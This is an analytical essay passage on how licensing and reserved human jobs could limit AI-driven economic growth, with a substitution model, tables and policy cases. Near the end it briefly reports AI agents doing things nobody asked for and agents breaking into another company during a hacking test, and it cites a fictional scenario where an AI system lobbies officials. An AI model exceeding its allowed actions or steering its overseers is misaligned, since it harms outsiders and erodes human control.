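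The two camps therefore agree more about hospitals than about factories. They mainly disagree about whether governments would let a parallel economy grow outside the ordinary rules. A scenario can show that this could happen, but it isn't evidence that it will. The scenario isn't the group's advice either. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group does recommend the future set out in its later Plan A.

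In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider regulation unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak in a year. Restrictions would have to last for decades over much of the world, while any government that didn't enforce them might multiply its output many times. But they don't rule out that regulation could prevent it, and they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 percent if AI can do most human work.

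### How much a reserved job can hold back

These forecasts depend partly on how far a few reserved jobs can limit everything else. Suppose output *Y* depends equally on *x*, the work that AI may do, and *z*, the work that the law reserves for people:

Y = 1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/z)

Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. If the law holds *z* at 1 while AI multiplies *x* by 10, output rises to only 1.82. Multiplying *x* by 100 gives 1.98, and no increase in *x* can bring output to 2. Human sign-off limits the speed of a single task in the same way.

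The ceiling of 2 depends on how easily people can use permitted work in place of reserved work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all. The general formula is

Y = (0.5x^ρ + 0.5z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The first formula is the case where σ is 0.5. Other values give very different results.

| Elasticity σ | Output when AI multiplies *x* by 100 | Ceiling on output |
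|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30 | None |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the US economy. With half of all work reserved, these estimates put the ceiling between about 1.8 and about 100, a range too wide to be very useful. The elasticity also measures how well machines replace workers in general, which may differ from how well permitted work replaces reserved work.

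The elasticity of substitution is close to zero for a single legally effective act, because even very good advice can't replace, say, a valid prescription. It is higher across the economy, where people can sometimes work around the restriction. A tenant who can't get a lawyer, for example, can ask a chatbot and represent herself. Such workarounds ease the bottleneck without any change in the law.

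The ceiling also depends on how much work the law reserves and whether people displaced by AI can move into reserved jobs. If the law reserved a tenth of the work instead of half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 10. If half the work were reserved but everyone in the open half of the economy moved into reserved jobs, *z* would double and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this movement in their headline figures, which is how they get a hundredfold increase in output with a tenth of tasks reserved. But licences obstruct this movement, since a displaced programmer can't quickly qualify to prescribe drugs.

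Even a low ceiling would allow fast growth for a while. If output doubled over ten years, it would grow by about 7 percent a year, several times the usual rate in rich countries.

### Larger gains and more to defend

The benefits of AI may become too large to refuse, as people who expect the barriers to fall often argue, but a bottleneck also makes reserved work more valuable, so the people who do it have more to lose. To compare the two effects in the model, suppose reserved workers earn the market value of what they add, which is 0.5 at the start, and AI could do their work as well as it does the rest.

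| AI multiplies open work by | Output with the rule | Earnings of reserved workers | Extra output without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 8.18 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 98.02 |

When AI has only doubled the amount of work done in jobs open to it, workers in jobs reserved for humans earn more than everyone together would gain from dropping the rule. When AI has increased that work tenfold, the gain is about five times those workers' earnings, so the winners could pay them their full income to accept the change and still keep most of the benefit.

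Large gains will therefore overcome the barriers only if someone can collect from the winners and strike a deal with the losers. An employer who keeps the savings can do this. West Coast ports bought their dockworkers' consent to mechanisation in 1960, and Paris moved its metro drivers to other jobs. It is much harder when the benefits go to millions of passengers or patients. Massachusetts officials argued publicly that driverless cars would prevent injuries, but dropped their plan after meeting the unions.

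Nobody has good evidence on whether rules give way faster when a technology is worth more. Erdil and Besiroglu list this as an open question. They are considering AI that might raise output tenfold or more, so few past technologies are comparable.

Their main historical case is England's bans on exporting machines and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and the government eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that a country struggles to stop a valuable technology from spreading abroad, but weak evidence about licensing, because English manufacturers were free to use the machines at home.

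### One permissive country

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. Arms control has limited the spread of nuclear weapons but has not stopped it, because governments badly want the military advantage they give. They think AI would create similar incentives, so one country's restrictions would give its rivals a reason to press ahead.

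The comparison fits some uses of AI much better than others. A government that fears its rivals has a strong reason to allow automated weapons factories, but it gains no military advantage by letting software renew statin prescriptions. Most medical licensing also depends on where the patient is, so a permissive country can export robots far more easily than it can treat Americans in their homes. Rivalry could therefore lead governments to loosen the rules for factories but not for clinics, much as in the *AI 2027* scenario.

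Falling behind other countries might still push a strict country to relax its rules. Suppose two countries start with equal output. The strict one doubles its output and then stops growing, while the other grows by 30 percent a year for ten years and reaches almost 14 times its starting point. The strict country is twice as rich as before but produces only about 13 percent of the combined total. Whether it relaxes its rules depends on how much voters and officials care about relative power. Warnings about China seem to have changed few votes in Congress so far, although no country has yet pulled ahead in this way.

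The argument also assumes that a permissive country can obtain capable AI. At present the United States can slow such a country by withholding advanced chips. That should become harder as developers learn to train models with less computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates, mainly from computer vision, that efficiency doubles every 9 to 16 months. Over five years, that would cut the computing power needed for a given model by a factor of 13 to 100. A government that relied on limiting large training runs would have to keep lowering its limit and monitor far more computers.

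### AI that applies, sues and lobbies

A capable AI system could help its developer through the approval process by doing some of the work that causes delays. Before an early drug trial, for example, companies spend far longer preparing the application than waiting for the FDA's answer. Better drafting could shorten the preparation, but part of that time is spent on laboratory studies, and the trial still takes as long as patients need to respond.

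If AI helps companies write applications faster, a new queue can form at the review stage. Utah's medical board already faced about 40 proposals for AI pilots. If every company could write a full application overnight, the state would need many more reviewers or would have to let AI do some of the reviewing, which it might be reluctant to do.

Opponents of a project can use AI too, so a neighbourhood group could challenge a data centre's permit as cheaply as the developer could defend it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that competition in legal services can turn productivity gains into an arms race. The recent growth in federal lawsuits by people without lawyers is consistent with that.

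The two camps make different predictions about lobbying. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI 2027*, an AI system wins over officials mainly through ordinary lobbying, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would work even if the system lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. Its advantage is that officials already rely on it for advice on everything else.

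How much officials depend on AI advisers may be more useful to watch than how persuasive a chatbot is in an experiment. For now, skilled human lobbying often fails. Waymo has money, a good safety record and well-connected allies, but it still can't carry paying passengers in New York.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) doubt that even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) would produce a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, an official or committee will still have to make the final decision, however good the application is.

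### Accidents with and without a permit

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that large, visible AI failures could frighten governments into much stricter rules, which would make regulation a more serious obstacle to growth than they otherwise expect.

Governments can restrict AI in response to harm only if people can see the harm and trace it to AI, and some official has the power to respond. Driverless cars meet these conditions. California acted against Cruise and Waymo within weeks, because both companies had permits that the state could restrict.

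Governments have responded much more slowly to misbehaving AI agents in 2026. In September, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. Governments had mostly debated, drafted and waited. The fastest restraint came from OpenAI itself, which had paused training for the second time since July.

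In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, even a public scandal doesn't stop the leading developer. A leaked memo leads to subpoenas from Congress and a joint committee of government and company representatives. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect system inside the company, partly because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Real officials could face the same conflict, because an accident strengthens the case for caution without weakening the fear of losing a race, and they may respond to either.

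### Why AI research meets few gates

Most barriers apply when AI does something to or for an outsider, such as treating a patient, carrying a passenger or filing a court paper. They don't apply when an AI company uses its own model to write code, run experiments and train a successor, because the company is not serving an outsider. No state requires a licence to do machine-learning research, and AI researchers have no union contract that limits automation. The company also doesn't need to sell the model. Liability still applies if the research harms outsiders, but only after the harm has happened.

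The law often distinguishes explicitly between a company's internal use of AI and its release to others. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they don't need the state's permission to proceed. *AI 2027* describes the same gap. Its leading developer has agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but the agreement covers only external deployment, so the institute learns nothing about the systems the company uses internally.

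As a result, capability can advance while licence and permit requirements limit its use. In the model, a company can keep raising *x* without asking anyone to change *z*.

The bottlenecks in research are mostly physical. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a model work at about 50 times human speed, yet they speed up the discovery of better algorithms only about fiftyfold, because experiments need computing power. Kapoor and colleagues, who are more sceptical, had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI can't yet fully automate research, but an agent that can't produce a good paper by itself may still save researchers a lot of time.

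A few gates do reach research:

- **Computing sites.** A refused permit or a slow grid connection can deprive researchers of computing power, although local bans seem likely to delay little of the capacity due in 2027.
- **Export controls.** These limit where companies can train models, and sometimes who may use them. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.
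- **Release rules.** The US early-access process can delay sales, which help to pay for research. It doesn't stop a developer from using an unreleased model in its own work.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest a more direct barrier, restricting the largest training runs. Regulators could enforce such a limit for some time because these runs need so much equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about ungated research, because they think AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. That is mostly true of the benefits, but a system can harm outsiders while its developer is still evaluating it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test of their hacking ability.

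Limiting use also leaves regulators with less evidence. Utah, for example, evaluates prescribing software by having physicians check real prescriptions. If that takes a year and the developer replaces its model every few months, the state will end up with good evidence about a model the developer no longer wants to use. The state would then have to repeat the test or trust that the new model is at least as safe.
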